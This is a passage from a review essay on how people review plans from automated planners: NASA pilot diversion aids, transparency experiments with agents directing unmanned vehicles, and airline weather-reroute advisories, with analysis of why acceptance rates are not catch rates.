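NASA later built the same method into a ground-based planner, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner. It was part of a plan to reduce the number of pilots on board by having one person on the ground assist several aircraft. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had twelve airline pilots play this role under time pressure. Each pilot diverted six aircraft in each of six scenarios, for a total of 432 diversions.

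The planner recommended an airport for each aircraft, with the same three levels of explanation as before. For half the aircraft, the best airport offered an 80% to 100% chance of landing on the first attempt. For the other half, the high-risk aircraft, the best chance was 40% to 65%.

Pilots trusted the planner more when it explained more (p < 0.05). The software also recorded how often they opened the airport weather or approach charts behind the recommendation, and how often they looked into other airports. The percentages below are shares of diversions.

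| | No explanation | Success estimate, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the data, low-risk aircraft | 61–65% | 28–34% |
| Checked the data, high-risk aircraft | 61–65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

The estimate of success apparently accounted for most of the difference, since adding the reasons changed these figures very little. Pilots with six aircraft to land spent their effort on the three that were in trouble, which is a sensible way to save time if the planner has assessed the risk correctly.

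The same habit could be harmful when the planner's model lacks something important, because a danger missing from the model does not lower the estimate. In Case 3 of the 1994 study, most of the pilots who were automatically shown the poor route also worked out another direction. Fewer of them might have looked for an alternative if a reassuring percentage had appeared beside that route.

Pilots are more likely to notice something new, such as a hospital nearby, by looking at other airports than by rechecking the planner's own weather reports. But they looked at other airports half as much when they saw a high chance of success.

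Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations, depending on the risk and the level of explanation. The paper's abstract and conclusion say that explanation increased agreement, but the researchers' own test found no significant effect (p > 0.10). The test was not sensitive, because the study had only twelve pilots and several of them accepted every recommendation in a given condition, which left little room for agreement to rise. The data therefore don't show whether explanation changed what pilots decided.

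Sadler and colleagues set up the scenarios so that, by the planner's own calculation, no aircraft had a better option than the recommended one. By that standard, every rejection was a mistake and the pilots had no poor plans to catch, so more agreement would not have shown better judgement.

The pilots may not have shared that standard. In interviews afterwards, they said distance and services for their own airline were among their main considerations in an emergency. Airline services were not among the main factors in the planner's calculation, so some of the rejections may have been sensible. Agreement rates alone do not distinguish pilots who rejected an airport for a good reason from those who misread the weather. A better experiment would combine the two NASA designs. It would give pilots several aircraft and little time, and withhold from the planner a fact that makes some of its low-risk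 recommendations wrong.

### Support before the diversion begins

All these planners offered a plan or a list of options once the trouble had started. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares AI recommendations with continuous support for professional pilots who may have to divert. Continuous support starts before the trouble does and highlights what matters as the flight goes on. For example, it might show that strong winds have ruled out one airport and that fog is forming at another. If a passenger then falls ill, the pilot already knows which airports are usable and can think about which has a hospital.

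The researchers attribute the difference to the direction of the pilot's reasoning. A pilot reasoning forward starts from the situation and works towards an option, while a pilot reasoning backward starts from a recommended airport and looks for reasons to accept or reject it. In the 1994 study, Pilot A9 began reviewing the suggested route in much the same way as a pilot reasoning backward.

The study found that support based on recommendations significantly hindered pilots from thinking beyond the system's limits and increased overreliance. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that the form of support affects whether pilots consider what it leaves out. Recommendations also brought good options to the pilots' attention, but the time spent reviewing them cancelled out the time saved.

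Continuous support can also leave things out. If a display tracks wind and fog but not hospitals, the pilot still has to think of hospitals. The advantage of continuous support is that it does not recommend an airport, so the pilot has to assess the options and may draw on other knowledge while doing so.

Pilots benefited when a recommendation confirmed the option they already favoured, or challenged it and led them to reconsider. Both uses require the pilot to have a preference first, so the researchers argue for keeping recommendations but placing them inside a system that supports forward reasoning. This resembles critiquing, but the pilot needs only a preferred airport, not the complete list of manoeuvres that slowed down users of the Emergency Flight Planner.

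Continuous support worked less well when a normal flight suddenly became abnormal. Pilots then tended to go back to reasoning from the recommendation. Much of the benefit could therefore disappear in the emergencies for which airlines would want the system, and the researchers say the system needs further measures to keep forward reasoning reliable. One possibility is to withhold the recommendation until the pilot names a preferred airport. A pilot who had kept up with the flight could do this in seconds.

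## Plans for teams of unmanned vehicles: does showing the reasoning help?

Sadler and colleagues measured how explanations changed pilots' trust and checking, but their scenarios contained no poor recommendations. Military researchers have run experiments in which some recommendations are wrong. One person oversees several unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, and a planning program, usually called an agent, recommends which to send on each mission. The researchers vary how much of the agent's reasoning the person sees.

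Most of these experiments follow a scheme that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes its three levels:

- Level 1 covers the agent's goal, its current state and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints it considered and the trade-offs between alternatives.
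- Level 3 covers the results it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

### When the operator has news that the agent lacks

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had college students play the operator of a team of unmanned vehicles. Before each mission, the student watched the vehicles' positions and received four messages, which could be patrol reports, news about a vehicle or intelligence from the commander. Two were relevant to the mission. The agent then offered a preferred Plan A and an alternative, Plan B, and the student chose one.

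Every student completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, Plan A suited everything the agent knew but was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. These were poor plans in the opening section's sense. The reasons on the screen were accurate, so a student could not catch a poor plan by finding a false statement in them.

At the lowest level, the student saw only the plan. The middle level added a text box and a wheel-shaped chart showing the agent's reasons, such as speed, sensor coverage and how well each vehicle suited the job. The highest level also showed the agent's uncertainty. For example, if the agent could not predict how fog might affect a vehicle's speed, the display included a line of text about it and made the matching part of the chart transparent.

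The following trial is invented, but it has the same structure. Four messages arrive:

1. A patrol has found the north fence intact.
2. A ground vehicle has finished recharging.
3. The commander wants to observe an anchored fishing boat without alerting its crew.
4. The boat will probably stay at anchor until evening.

The mission is to observe the boat. Plan A sends a helicopter drone that arrives in four minutes, and Plan B sends a small, quiet vessel that arrives in eleven.

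A student who sees only the plans has to remember the commander's message and think of the drone's noise without knowing why the agent prefers the drone. If the screen also gives the reasons, she can see that the agent prefers the drone because it is faster, and she knows from the fourth message that speed hardly matters here. Noise isn't among the reasons, so she concludes that the agent ignored it, rejects Plan A and sends the vessel. At the highest level, the screen adds that fog might slow the drone. This weakens the case for Plan A a little more, but there is still nothing on the screen about noise.

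The table shows how often the students in the experiment chose correctly. The first two columns come from the rates and differences Bhaskara reports, and the last is calculated from them.

| What the student saw | Accepted good plans | Rejected poor plans | Average mistakes in eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 2.6 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 1.6 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 1.1 |

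Someone who always chose Plan A would have made three mistakes in eight missions. Reviewing the bare plan prevented only less than half a mistake per eight missions, while reviewing it with reasons and uncertainty on the screen prevented nearly two.

The catch rate rose from 55% to 81% while false rejections fell from 24% to 11%. General suspicion cannot explain this, because more suspicious students would also have rejected more good plans. d′, the measure of discrimination from the equipment-repair section, rose from about 0.8 with the plan only to 1.6 with reasons and 2.1 with uncertainty.

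Showing the agent's reasons helped students with both kinds of plan, but showing its uncertainty significantly improved only their rejection of poor ones. Seeing the uncertainty may have helped students decide which part of the agent's case to question. For example, if the agent is shown to be unsure how fog will affect a drone and a message has just reported thick fog, the student can see which part of the agent's reasoning the message affects. An agent can report this kind of uncertainty only if its model includes the relevant factor.

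Response time and workload did not increase with transparency, so students did not get these gains by working longer or harder. They also trusted the agent's choices more at the highest level of transparency than at the lowest, even though they rejected more of its poor plans, so higher trust need not mean less careful review.

The poor plans in this experiment were easier to catch than a poor reroute would be. The missing fact had just arrived in a message, and the students knew that some messages mattered, whereas the pilots in the 1994 study had to think of forecast error without any prompt. Students who rejected Plan A also had Plan B ready, so choosing at random would have caught half the poor plans. Pilots who rejected the eastern route had to find another way round the storms.

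The students' cultural background may also have mattered. Chen (2021), in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, summarises an experiment with participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Participants from the culture that the researchers associated with Taiwan were more inclined to accept recommendations from an agent that revealed little about itself. A catch rate measured in one country for a plan shown without reasoning may therefore not apply in another.

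### Adding assumptions and the age of a report

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar task in which participants defended a base. Participants again received messages before each mission, so the agent's mistakes probably again came from lacking information that only the operator had. This time even the lowest level of transparency included reasons. The next level added predicted results, and the highest added what the agent was unsure of and what it had assumed about it. One display warned that a search might take an unknown length of time and that the agent assumed "the man will be found quickly".

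That display prints the assumption beside the plan, as the opening section suggested for deliberate simplifications. An operator who has just read that the man knows the area and is hiding can see at once that the assumption is doubtful.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) report in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that participants performed best at the highest level of transparency, without a higher workload. But they took significantly longer to respond, unlike Mercado's students. We would expect longer responses if people read the assumptions and thought about them. The delay would matter less when planning tomorrow's patrols than in a damaged aircraft.

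Overall performance can improve without people catching more poor plans. Suppose students still catch 67% of poor plans, but their acceptance of good plans rises from 87% to 97%. If five of every eight plans are good, their overall accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, counts a higher percentage of correct responses in one study as a replication of gains in both accepting good plans and rejecting poor ones. For plan review, the gains in the two rates need to be replicated separately.

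More information can also undo a benefit. In two experiments that Chen and colleagues describe, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while handling messages and looking for threats. An agent named RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog, and some saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

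In the first experiment, participants knew about their original route but not about the proposed one. Those who saw the reason for a recommendation wrongly accepted significantly fewer recommendations than those who saw none, without wrongly rejecting more. Adding the age of the report brought wrong acceptances back to about the level seen without any reason. It is unclear whether RoboLeader's bad recommendations came from missing information, so the result is better evidence of how people use reasons than of how they find gaps in a model.

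Knowing the age of a report is useful in principle, and might have made a pilot doubt the gap between two storms. But after an hour, the fog in a report may have cleared, thickened or stayed the same, and participants had to work out which was likely while doing two other jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest that people found the age ambiguous. The displays in Mercado's and Stowers' experiments gave participants more help interpreting the uncertainty by connecting it to the plan, for example to a vehicle's speed or the length of a search.

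In the second convoy experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the effect of the stated reasons then depended on the person. The reasons harmed the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. When people can compare the routes themselves, a stated reason may lead some of them to skip the comparison.

### When the planted fault is a mistake in the program

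Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and other researchers in Australia have run several experiments with a different kind of wrong advice. A program called the Recommender advises which of two vehicles to send. The right choice depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, and the weight of each factor varies by mission. Conditions such as rain can raise or lower a vehicle's scores.

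*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which the Recommender was wrong on 20% of missions because it had missed a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. Participants needed no outside information, because a symbol on their map showed each condition, the score it affected and the size of the effect.

An invented mission shows how a participant could catch the mistake. Travel time carries 80% of the weight, and a lower score is better. Vehicle 1 scores 30 and Vehicle 2 scores 36, but rain on Vehicle 1's path raises its score to 40, so Vehicle 2 is better. The Recommender leaves out the rain, compares 30 with 36 and recommends Vehicle 1.

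With low transparency, the participant sees the weights and the recommendation. With high transparency, the participant also sees a bar chart of the scores the Recommender used, with a symbol for each condition it included. The participant can see that the map has a rain symbol on Vehicle 1's path and the chart has none. But the chart puts a green border around Vehicle 1's shorter bar, so someone who looks only at the chart will wrongly conclude that Vehicle 1 is clearly better.

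This mistake only superficially resembles an unmodeled constraint, because a second program with the same map data could find it by comparing the symbols, as VAL did with the missing focusing step. The task is a favourable test of transparency because the screen contains both the correct information and evidence of exactly where the Recommender went wrong.

Even so, high transparency did not help people catch more bad recommendations. In the first experiment, 73 students each completed 150 missions. They accepted 92% of good recommendations with high transparency and 88% with low, a significant difference. They rejected slightly fewer bad recommendations with high transparency, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09 across the three display conditions). In the second experiment, 88 students again accepted more good recommendations with high transparency, and they made correct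 decisions faster, but transparency had no significant effect on how often they rejected bad recommendations.

Tatasciore and colleagues combined the two experiments with four earlier ones, because two alone might have missed an effect. Across all six, high transparency made people faster and better at telling good advice from bad, and it lowered their workload. Their judgement improved because they accepted more of the good advice. They did not reject significantly more of the bad advice, and they became more biased towards agreeing.

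These findings are consistent because d′ can rise when reviewers reject fewer good plans, even if they catch no more poor ones. In an invented example where the catch rate stays at 70%, a fall in false rejections from 12% to 8% raises d′ from 1.7 to 1.9. The reviewer also agrees with the program more often overall, so a standard measure of bias shifts towards agreement. That shift therefore partly reflects the same fall in false rejections and need not mean that people had stopped checking. The change would help an organisation that wants to avoid wasting good plans, but not one that relies on the reviewer to stop dangerous ones.

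Participants often skipped the reasoning when they could. In one part of each experiment, they could choose for each mission whether to see the full display. They chose to see it on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and 33 of the 161 students never chose it. Students in the first experiment chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult. Sadler's pilots similarly saved effort by checking less when the planner rated the risk as low. Letting people choose did not make their decisions more accurate.

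Chen cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues as evidence that people may trust an unreliable agent too much when they see its predictions.

A general confidence figure doesn't appear to solve the problem either. The title of another study of unmanned vehicles gives its main finding: *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*. This need not conflict with Mercado's result, because a warning that fog may slow the drone gives the operator something specific to check, unlike a confidence figure of 70%.

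### What a list of reasons can reveal

Chen and colleagues explain how transparency might help with information that only the human has. In their example, an agent lists x, y and z as the constraints its plan takes into account. The operator knows from an intelligence report that z no longer matters and tells the agent to ignore it. Without the list, the operator might never have realised that z was affecting the plan.

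In that example the agent takes into account a factor it should ignore, and the operator can see that factor on the screen. An unmodeled constraint, w, isn't shown, so the operator has to think of it, look for it among x, y and z, and realise that its absence matters.

In the invented mission with the fishing boat, the list helps a student who remembers the commander's message and knows that drones are loud. Without it, she might have assumed that the agent had allowed for noise. Another student may have missed the message, or may not know how far a drone's sound carries over water. To her, a list of speed, coverage and suitability looks complete, and it may even be reassuring, because three sensible reasons suggest that someone has thought the matter through.

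Showing the reasons can therefore help reviewers reject a plan only when they already know what the planner missed. This may account for much of the difference between the experiments. Mercado's students received the crucial fact in a message shortly before the decision, and the list helped them see that the agent had not used it. In the Australian task, the crucial fact was one symbol among several on a map, and participants could decide without comparing it with the chart. The two tasks also differed in their displays, time limits and error rates, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

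*Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (2021) describes an experiment that addresses incomplete models more directly. Participants oversaw unmanned aircraft that had to photograph unidentified vessels, visit the assets under their protection and sometimes deliver pallets. The planner relied on four assumptions:

- All the targets were unknown.
- The aircraft could do the tasks in any order.
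- Targets and assets moved at about the same speed.
- Every aircraft had enough resources to finish its mission.

Each assumption can be wrong. For instance, if one asset urgently needs a pallet of medical supplies, the order of the tasks matters, and a plan that delivers the pallet last is poor. The experiment tested whether participants could identify plans that were invalid because the model was incomplete, and whether they could improve the plans by adding timing constraints, such as delivering the pallet before photographing the second vessel.

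This is harder than choosing Plan B, because participants have to work out what is wrong and how to fix it. It is also closer to what a dispatcher does with a poor route.

### How often the program is wrong

Mercado's agent was wrong on three out of eight missions and the Recommender on one out of five. An airline would be unlikely to keep a planner that failed so often. With error rates this high, researchers can collect many decisions about bad advice, but participants also learn to expect it.

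The Australian participants also had explicit warning. Their instructions called the Recommender "a highly reliable system" but said it was not perfect and might not always recommend the best plan. The students first completed 20 missions without its help, so they knew how to work out the answer themselves. After each later mission, they learned whether the Recommender had been right. By the end of 150 missions, they had seen it give bad advice about thirty times.

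A dispatcher may use a planner for months without seeing an obvious failure. Chen and colleagues note that highly reliable systems can encourage automation bias, as can inexperience and a high workload. Transparency may be better suited to the opposite problem, in which people reject good advice from an unreliable program. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) examines how transparency interacts with a program's error rate, and Tatasciore and colleagues write that transparency can reduce these mistaken rejections. But with a planner that is nearly always right, the main worry is that someone will accept a rare poor plan.

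A simple calculation shows how strongly the error rate could affect the catch rate, even if reviewers remained just as attentive and skilled. Suppose that each plan gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is. The impressions of good plans centre on 0 and those of poor plans on d′, with the same normal spread of 1. The reviewer rejects every plan above some cut-off k. If a share p of all plans is poor and the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best cut-off is

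k = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′.

As poor plans become rarer, the cut-off rises, because a plan that looks slightly suspicious is more likely to be good. The table uses a d′ of 2.1, the value for Mercado's students at the highest level of transparency.

| Share of plans that are poor | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 8 | 79% | 10% |
| 1 in 5 | 65% | 4% |
| 1 in 50 | 21% | 0.2% |

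The first row is very close to the students' results: they caught 81% of the poor plans and rejected 11% of the good ones. If only one plan in fifty were poor, equally capable reviewers with the same aim would let almost four out of five poor plans through. The 81% catch rate in the laboratory is therefore a bad guide to the catch rate with a reliable planner.

The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If accepting a poor plan did about 30 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the best catch rate when one plan in fifty is poor would return to 79%. An airline could reasonably want its dispatchers to be this cautious near thunderstorms, but with a 10% false rejection rate, they would reject about six good plans for every poor one they caught.

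It is uncertain whether people adjust to the stakes like this. In their first experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues labelled half the missions as high-risk and told students they would lose more of their bonus for a wrong choice on those. This changed neither the accuracy of their decisions nor how often they asked for the full display. In an earlier experiment with a similar task and the same kind of incentive, however, higher stakes made people check more and reject more of the bad advice. Losing a few dollars may also affect people less than the prospect of flying into a storm.

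Testing reviewers with a realistic error rate would take much longer. Each Australian session had 150 missions, lasted about two and a half hours including training, and gave each participant 30 bad recommendations. If one recommendation in fifty were bad, the same session would contain only three. Each participant would need to complete 1,500 missions, or about ten sessions, to make as many decisions about bad advice.

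## Reroute advisories judged by working dispatchers and traffic managers

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually planted the bad advice and knew which plans a reviewer should reject. NASA and two airlines have instead collected judgments from current and retired dispatchers and traffic managers on routes that software generated from real weather and traffic. Nobody had sorted these routes into good and poor beforehand, so the judgments show what experienced people object to more clearly than how often they miss something.

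### Shortcuts around storms that have moved

Airline dispatchers file a flight plan 45 minutes before the aircraft leaves the gate. If the forecast shows storms, they plan a wide detour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may also send groups of flights along standard detours, called playbook routes. The storms then move, but dispatchers and traffic managers are often too busy on such days to look for a better route for every flight.

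*Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) describes Dynamic Weather Routes, a NASA program that searches for airborne flights with a large bend in their route and tries a direct line to a point farther along. If the line would meet forecast storms, the program adds one or two turning points to avoid them. When it finds a saving of about five minutes or more, it adds the flight to a list and sounds an alert.

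American Airlines began testing the program at its operations centre in Fort Worth in July 2012. A coordinator, who normally dealt with air traffic control, opened the proposed route on a map and could change it. If the route looked workable, the coordinator printed a picture of it and carried it to the flight's dispatcher. A dispatcher who agreed could send the route to the crew, who could then request it from a controller.

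### What the airline's staff accepted

In the first three months, the program proposed routes for 637 American Airlines flights. The airline had enough staff to evaluate only 156 of them. Coordinators and dispatchers accepted 71 of those routes (45%), either as proposed or with changes. They cancelled another 67 without giving a verdict, which leaves 18 of the 156.

The cancellations make the 45% hard to interpret. Staff were supposed to cancel a route that was unacceptable at the time but might be acceptable later. But Evans, Sridhar and McNally write in *Improving Operational Acceptability of Dynamic Weather Routes* that dispatchers might also cancel for reasons unrelated to the route, such as workload, and they leave cancellations out of their analysis. Leaving them out of the 2012 figures raises the acceptance rate to 80% (71 of 89).

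In a later account of the trial, Evans and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 65% for reviewed advisories. Many of those decisions may have been easy. Borchers (2014) studied 752 flights with accepted advisories from 2013 and found that most of the potential savings came from direct routes in clear weather. Accepting such a route takes little judgement about storms, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how staff would handle a route like the one between two storms in the 1994 study.

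Staff gave four main reasons for rejecting routes:

- The route crossed airspace where flights arriving at Dallas were merging and descending.
- It conflicted with a playbook route or another standard detour.
- It passed too close to bad weather.
- It went through congested airspace.

The developers had left the arrival areas open to the search on purpose, because traffic there is sometimes light enough for a controller to allow a shortcut. In response to some of the other objections, they changed the program to discard routes through storm gaps narrower than a set width, such as 25 nautical miles, and to show when a standard detour applied to a flight. The gap rule deals with the same danger that the eastern route posed in the 1994 study, without relying on each reviewer to think of it.

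Tech Briefs' summary of more than two years of the trial still lists closeness to weather and to merging arrivals as the most common reasons for changing or rejecting a route. The summary includes the months before the gap rule, so it doesn't show whether the rule reduced objections about closeness to weather.

### Congestion shown on the screen

Controllers divide airspace into sectors, and a sector is congested when it holds at least as many aircraft as its controller can safely handle. The program did not account for congestion when it searched for routes, but it displayed the predicted load of each sector. The trial's ground rules, set with the Fort Worth air traffic control centre, barred requests for routes that led into an overloaded sector within 30 minutes, and the researchers told staff not to accept such routes.

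McNally and colleagues checked 83 accepted routes, including 12 that staff had created themselves with the tool, and reported that three broke the rule. Two of these flights were already in a congested sector, and the third would have entered one 18 minutes later. They concluded that users paid attention to the congestion display.

The rejections that cite congestion support this, but the count of three is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of all proposed routes that broke the rule. If that share was 40%, staff filtered out nearly all of the routes that broke it. If it was only 4%, staff would have accepted about three in 83 even without looking at the display.

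The count may also be too low. The three routes come from a group of ten that looked more congested than the path the aircraft flew. The researchers put flights that would have met the same congestion on either route into a separate group of 65, and some of those may have broken the rule too.

### The controller as a second reviewer

A route that the airline accepted still needed a controller's clearance. In the first three months, NASA could attribute only 11 reroutes to the program, and these saved a total of 78 minutes. Evans and colleagues found that 40% of accepted advisories led to a route change with an actual saving within 30 minutes. In a large majority of cases, the controller's route did not exactly match the one the airline had accepted.

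Some of the shortfall came from delay, because the aircraft kept flying while staff carried printouts and made telephone calls. In one case, the saving shrank from 2.9 minutes to 1.2 by the time the change took effect.

Controllers also seem to have judged routes differently. Evans and colleagues compared decisions from 29 days in 2014 with the routes that aircraft flew in April 2015. The table shows how many of the routes with at least one added turning point consisted of segments from the April record.

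| Decision | Routes | Made up of segments flown in April 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers accepted | 44 | 25% |
| Dispatchers rejected or changed | 17 | 59% |
| Controllers issued | 28 | 93% |
| Controllers changed or did not issue | 44 | 25% |

Dispatchers showed no preference for familiar routes, but controllers apparently did. Part of the difference arises because controllers wrote many of the issued routes themselves and would naturally use ones they knew. Still, it suggests that a second reviewer helps most when they have different knowledge from the first. For example, a dispatcher knows the flight's fuel and schedule, and a controller knows which routes cause trouble in the next sector.

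### Editing a route instead of refusing it

NASA's multi-flight common route tool gives traffic managers an advisory covering several aircraft. Its search accounts for winds and the predicted movement of storms. In one example, storms in Texas had moved north, but a playbook route was still sending westbound flights on a long southern detour. The tool merged nine of them at one point and sent them directly to El Paso, which saved 53 minutes in total.

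Two NASA evaluations describe what the tool was not built to consider:

- how much traffic each sector can handle;
- whether a route crosses busy arrival or departure areas;
- whether it runs along a sector boundary or clips a sector's corner, which makes extra work for controllers;
- restrictions at particular crossing points, and agreements between control facilities;
- local traffic measures, such as a minimum distance between aircraft in a merging stream.

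Bilimoria, Hayashi and Sheth report the first evaluation, held in 2016, in *Subject Matter Expert Evaluation of Multi-Flight Common Route Advisories*. They write that such factors are so specific to local airspace that they are difficult to program accurately and completely. They had the traffic manager supply these factors and provided a map on which to move the route. After each change, the tool updated the time savings, the sector loads and the warnings about nearby weather.

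In that evaluation, five recently retired traffic managers worked with the traffic frozen. Bilimoria, Hayashi and Sheth repeated it in 2017 with moving traffic and four people who had managed traffic at the Houston control centre for 9 to 14 years (*Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Dynamic Multi-Flight Common Route Advisories*). The experts rated each advisory from 1 to 7, both as generated and after any editing, and the researchers counted 5 or more as acceptable.

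| Evaluation | Ratings | Acceptable as generated | Acceptable after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth airspace, 2016 | 100 | 55% | 86% |
| Houston airspace, 2016 | 100 | 22% | 75% |
| Houston airspace, 2017 | 120 | 37% | 81% |

If the 2017 experts could only have approved or refused advisories, they would have had to reject 63% of them and lose the time those would have saved. Editing made about 53 more of the 120 advisories acceptable. For example, the experts edited ten of the 11 advisories they had initially rated 2, and then rated all ten 7.

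The figures after editing are less certain than those before, because each expert graded their own edits. The four experts also judged the same 30 scenarios, so their 120 ratings provide less information than ratings of 120 different advisories would. The experts had no time limit and none of a traffic manager's other duties. In the timed replanning experiments described earlier, people made more routing errors when a program handled only some of the requirements and left the rest to them.

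### Arrivals on the wrong side of Dallas

In five of the 30 scenarios in 2017, a line of storms blocked flights approaching Dallas/Fort Worth from the south-east. The tool advised routing them through a point south-west of the airport. This plan was better on every factor the tool modelled, since it saved time and avoided the forecast storms.

The experts rated these advisories low for three reasons. The arriving aircraft would cross the path of flights taking off to the south. Fort Worth controllers would have less distance in which to put the arrivals in order for landing. The aircraft would also have to make a large turn at the boundary between the Houston and Fort Worth control centres.

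The researchers do not describe the individual edits, but a manager might repair an advisory by moving the merge point to keep arrivals clear of departures, then checking whether the new path meets a storm and how much time it still saves. If it saves four minutes per flight instead of seven, the advisory is still worth having. If the storms leave no room beside the departures, the manager would keep the flights on their existing detour.

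A fixed rule against crossing departures would not replace this judgement. In the 2016 evaluation, Houston advisories received ratings about two points higher when circumstances such as light traffic or the time of day made a normally unacceptable route acceptable.

The tool sometimes drew routes ahead of a moving storm system. These routes stayed well away from the storms, but the experts were often uncomfortable with them because they did not fully trust the forecast. They preferred to pass behind the storms, and when they could not move a route there, they gave even the final version a low rating. The pilots in 1994 had to doubt the forecast in the same way to reject the eastern route.

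### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines use Flyways, a commercial program from Airspace Intelligence, while planning flights. It alerts them to possible improvements, such as a small change of path that would give the aircraft a better wind. The dispatcher is already working on a route when the alert arrives, so this is closer to critiquing than to the suggestion-first design.

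Karen Kwon reports in *Aerospace America* that dispatchers accepted 32% of the program's suggestions in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The airline licensed the program starting in January 2021. Skift reports that dispatchers copy the suggested routes they like into the airline's existing planning system and can keep working if the suggestions stop.

The published savings come from the airline, which says that it used 480,000 fewer gallons of fuel after the six-month pilot and that Flyways saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022. Neither article explains how the airline estimated what the flights would have used without the program.

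When a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion, Flyways prompts the dispatcher for a reason and uses the answers in later suggestions. This could bring missing considerations into the model, as the objections at American Airlines did, but only if dispatchers notice the problem. If they regularly overlook a problem, their acceptances would teach the program that routes with that problem are good. Kwon writes that some data has to be filtered out to keep the program from simply imitating dispatchers, but that is a different problem.

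### Why acceptance is not a catch rate

An acceptance rate is the share of all suggestions that reviewers accept, while a catch rate is the share of poor suggestions that they catch. In the following invented example, two airlines each review 100 suggested routes and accept 45.

| | Airline A | Airline B |
|---|---|---|
| Good routes accepted | 45 | 36 |
| Good routes refused | 0 | 44 |
| Poor routes accepted | 0 | 9 |
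| Poor routes refused | 55 | 11 |
| Acceptance rate | 45% | 45% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 55% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 55% |

An acceptance record alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch poor routes, because an airline whose reviewers make no mistakes could have the same record as one whose reviewers choose at random. None of the acceptance figures from American Airlines, NASA's laboratory or Alaska Airlines comes with an independent judgement of which routes were poor.

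The reasons staff give for refusing a route do not establish that the refusal was correct. McNally and colleagues write that rejections over arrival traffic clearly show that staff knew which routes controllers would not accept. But the researchers report no check with the controllers, who might have allowed some of those routes when traffic was light. Accepted routes are no easier to judge, because a reviewer who missed a problem would not have mentioned it.

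Results from actual flights can fill part of the gap. On one day of the American Airlines trial, a coordinator accepted similar shortcuts for four westbound flights, but no dispatcher was available to request them. Controllers gave the third flight nearly the same route anyway. The flight saved 7.6 minutes and crossed an area with some weather without apparent manoeuvring, which suggests the coordinator had judged that route correctly.

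Researchers could apply this kind of check more widely. *Dynamic Weather Routes*, a paper on two years of the trial, analyzes how far accepted routes stayed clear of the weather ahead. Researchers could use weather records to do the same for refused routes, even though nobody flew them. Refusals based on arrival traffic would be harder to judge, because a controller might have made room for the extra flight.

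### How these reviewers differed from the 1994 pilots

Dispatchers and traffic managers seem to have been better placed to notice what their programs left out than the pilots who reviewed the eastern route. This is an inference, because the studies used different people, tasks and software, and none of them varied the conditions described below.

The most important difference is probably that the staff had a safe alternative. A dispatcher who refused a shortcut left the aircraft on a route that already avoided the storms. Refusing a good suggestion meant losing a few minutes, so staff could refuse whenever they had doubts. In Case 3 of the 1994 study, a storm blocked the original route, so pilots who refused the program's suggestion had to find another way around.

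The omissions at Fort Worth and Houston were also familiar, and the same few objections came up repeatedly. Flights arrive at Dallas every day, and a traffic manager with ten years' experience has probably seen many proposed reroutes that would have crossed the path of those arrivals. The 1994 pilots, by contrast, had to recognise the danger in a single unusual pattern of storms, using a program they had learned that day.

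At American Airlines, the screen showed one factor that the planner left out, and a definite rule applied to it. Checking whether a route enters an overloaded sector within 30 minutes takes much less imagination than asking what would happen if a forecast were wrong. Reviewers would not have this help with factors that the display omits. The traffic managers in the 2017 evaluation sometimes wanted to see spacing restrictions and other reroutes in the area, which the tool did not show.

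Being able to edit routes is a weaker explanation, because the 1994 pilots could also draw their own, and pilot A9 drew the better route before rejecting it. The traffic managers may have gained more from knowing what to change than from having a tool to change it.

Akhtar, a flight operations supervisor, writes in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers* that there is little published evidence on how dispatchers use predictive software when they release flights. He asks whether the software's recommendations might anchor dispatchers' first assessment of a situation. A replay of recorded traffic could test this. Working dispatchers would review a day's advisories, most of them sound, with a few that a separate panel had judged poor. Half would see each advisory immediately, and the other half would see it only after checking the weather and naming their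 own route.

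## People reviewing plans written by language models

The dispatchers and traffic managers reviewed routes from programs whose developers knew exactly what the search took into account. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce new text, can write a plan without any such search. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a booking system, and many agents show the user a plan before they start work.

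### What changes when the plan is prose

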